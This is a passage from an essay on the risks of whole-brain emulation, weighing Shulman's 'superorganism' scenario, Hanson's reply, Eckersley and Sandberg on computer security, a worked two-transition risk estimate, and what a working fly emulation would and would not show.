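Even if every copy were accurate, the population of uploads might not have ordinary human values. Shulman argues that competition would favour people who were willing to let others copy and delete them. An employer could store a copy of a worker at their most alert, make a new copy from it for each short task and delete the new copy afterwards. This might make workers several times more productive, but only if they accepted deletion.

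Employers could also train thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best performers and copy those for the next round. After many rounds, the surviving uploads might be very unlike the original volunteers and could have lost their human values, even if every copy was accurate.

Shulman calls a group of related copies that will sacrifice themselves for shared aims a "superorganism". He imagines a war in which striking first would destroy the enemy, but the attacker would lose 90% of its own population. Ordinary people would be horrified by that loss, but a superorganism that could soon replace its members might treat it much like its daily deletions of members.

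Shulman also describes how emulation could improve safety by letting two rival powers form joint inspection teams from copies of people each side trusted. The powers would reset the copies regularly so they couldn't carry secrets home. Such teams might be able to enforce a treaty on dangerous technology when human inspectors couldn't. The same methods could support a permanent dictatorship, so he recommends choosing and testing the first uploads very carefully.

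Robin Hanson, the economist who advises Eon, describes a world of emulations in which, by Shulman's summary, businesses would keep copying skilled workers until wages fell to the cost of the computers the copies run on. The economy might double every few weeks, but most jobs would pay less than a biological human needs to live on. For people to flourish as Andregg promises, they would then need property or some other income.

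In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson argues that the superorganisms are unlikely to grow very large. Shared values are common in families and small teams but much harder to maintain across a nation. Copies that kept returning to one saved version would also lose the skills they had learned in different jobs. He thinks property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the benefits of cooperation, and that uploads could agree to the terms of their lives before anyone copied them.

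Hanson is probably right that sharing an origin doesn't guarantee cooperation on a large scale. But his alternative depends on enforceable property rights, and an upload's most important property is the computer time it runs on. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that emulation is comparatively safe if owners can protect their computers, but more likely to destabilise world politics if computing power is easy to steal.

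Eckersley and Sandberg also think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They tentatively favour open research as another way to make emulation safer, provided that the computers running it are secure. If they aren't, publishing the software could make emulation more dangerous.

The memo's cost estimate makes Hanson's economy look far off. At five times human speed, an hour of an emulated person's work would cost about $8,000, 40 times the memo's assumed rate for a senior professional. No employer would make millions of copies at that price. The danger Shulman describes becomes serious only if emulations become much cheaper, and Andregg's hopes also depend on that.

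Finally, a world with emulations could still build superintelligent AI. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, calls this a second transition. Emulated researchers might handle it better than ordinary people, but humanity would have to survive both transitions. Suppose, for illustration, that going straight to AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. If emulation carried a 10% risk and reduced the later risk from AI to 12%, the total would be about 21%, slightly higher than the risk of going straight to AI. Emulation could therefore make AI safer without reducing the total risk.

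### What a working insect emulation would change

A faithful fly emulation would provide useful evidence for some of these arguments and hardly any for others:

| Argument | What a working fly emulation could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate upload keeps a person's values | Whether a copy's learned preferences stay lifelike as it has new experiences | Whether this also works for honesty, loyalty and moral judgement |
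| Uploads can keep up with AI | How much detail each neuron and synapse needs, and therefore how much memory | Whether an emulation can compete with AI that uses the same computers |
| Partial success makes AI more dangerous | Whether researchers had to discover general learning rules along the way | Whether those rules would improve AI, and whether companies would use them safely |
| Competition would change the population of uploads | Almost nothing | Laws, computer security and the price of hardware |
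| Emulation would let people flourish | That the method can work on a small brain | Who could afford an upload, and whether it would arrive in time |

Evidence about values would have to come from an emulated fly that can learn. Researchers would need to give it new experiences over days or weeks, for example by pairing some smells with food and others with punishment, and then check whether its preferences changed as a living fly's would.

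Scanning kills the fly, so researchers couldn't compare the copy with the original later. They could instead raise a group of flies in the same way, scan some and let the others live. If the copies gradually came to differ from the living flies more than the living flies differed from one another, something in the emulation would be wrong.

They could also deliberately add small errors to the copy's learning rules and measure how long ordinary behavioural tests took to detect them. If some errors stayed hidden for most of a fly's life, a few weeks of good behaviour would not be enough reason to trust a human upload with a powerful AI.
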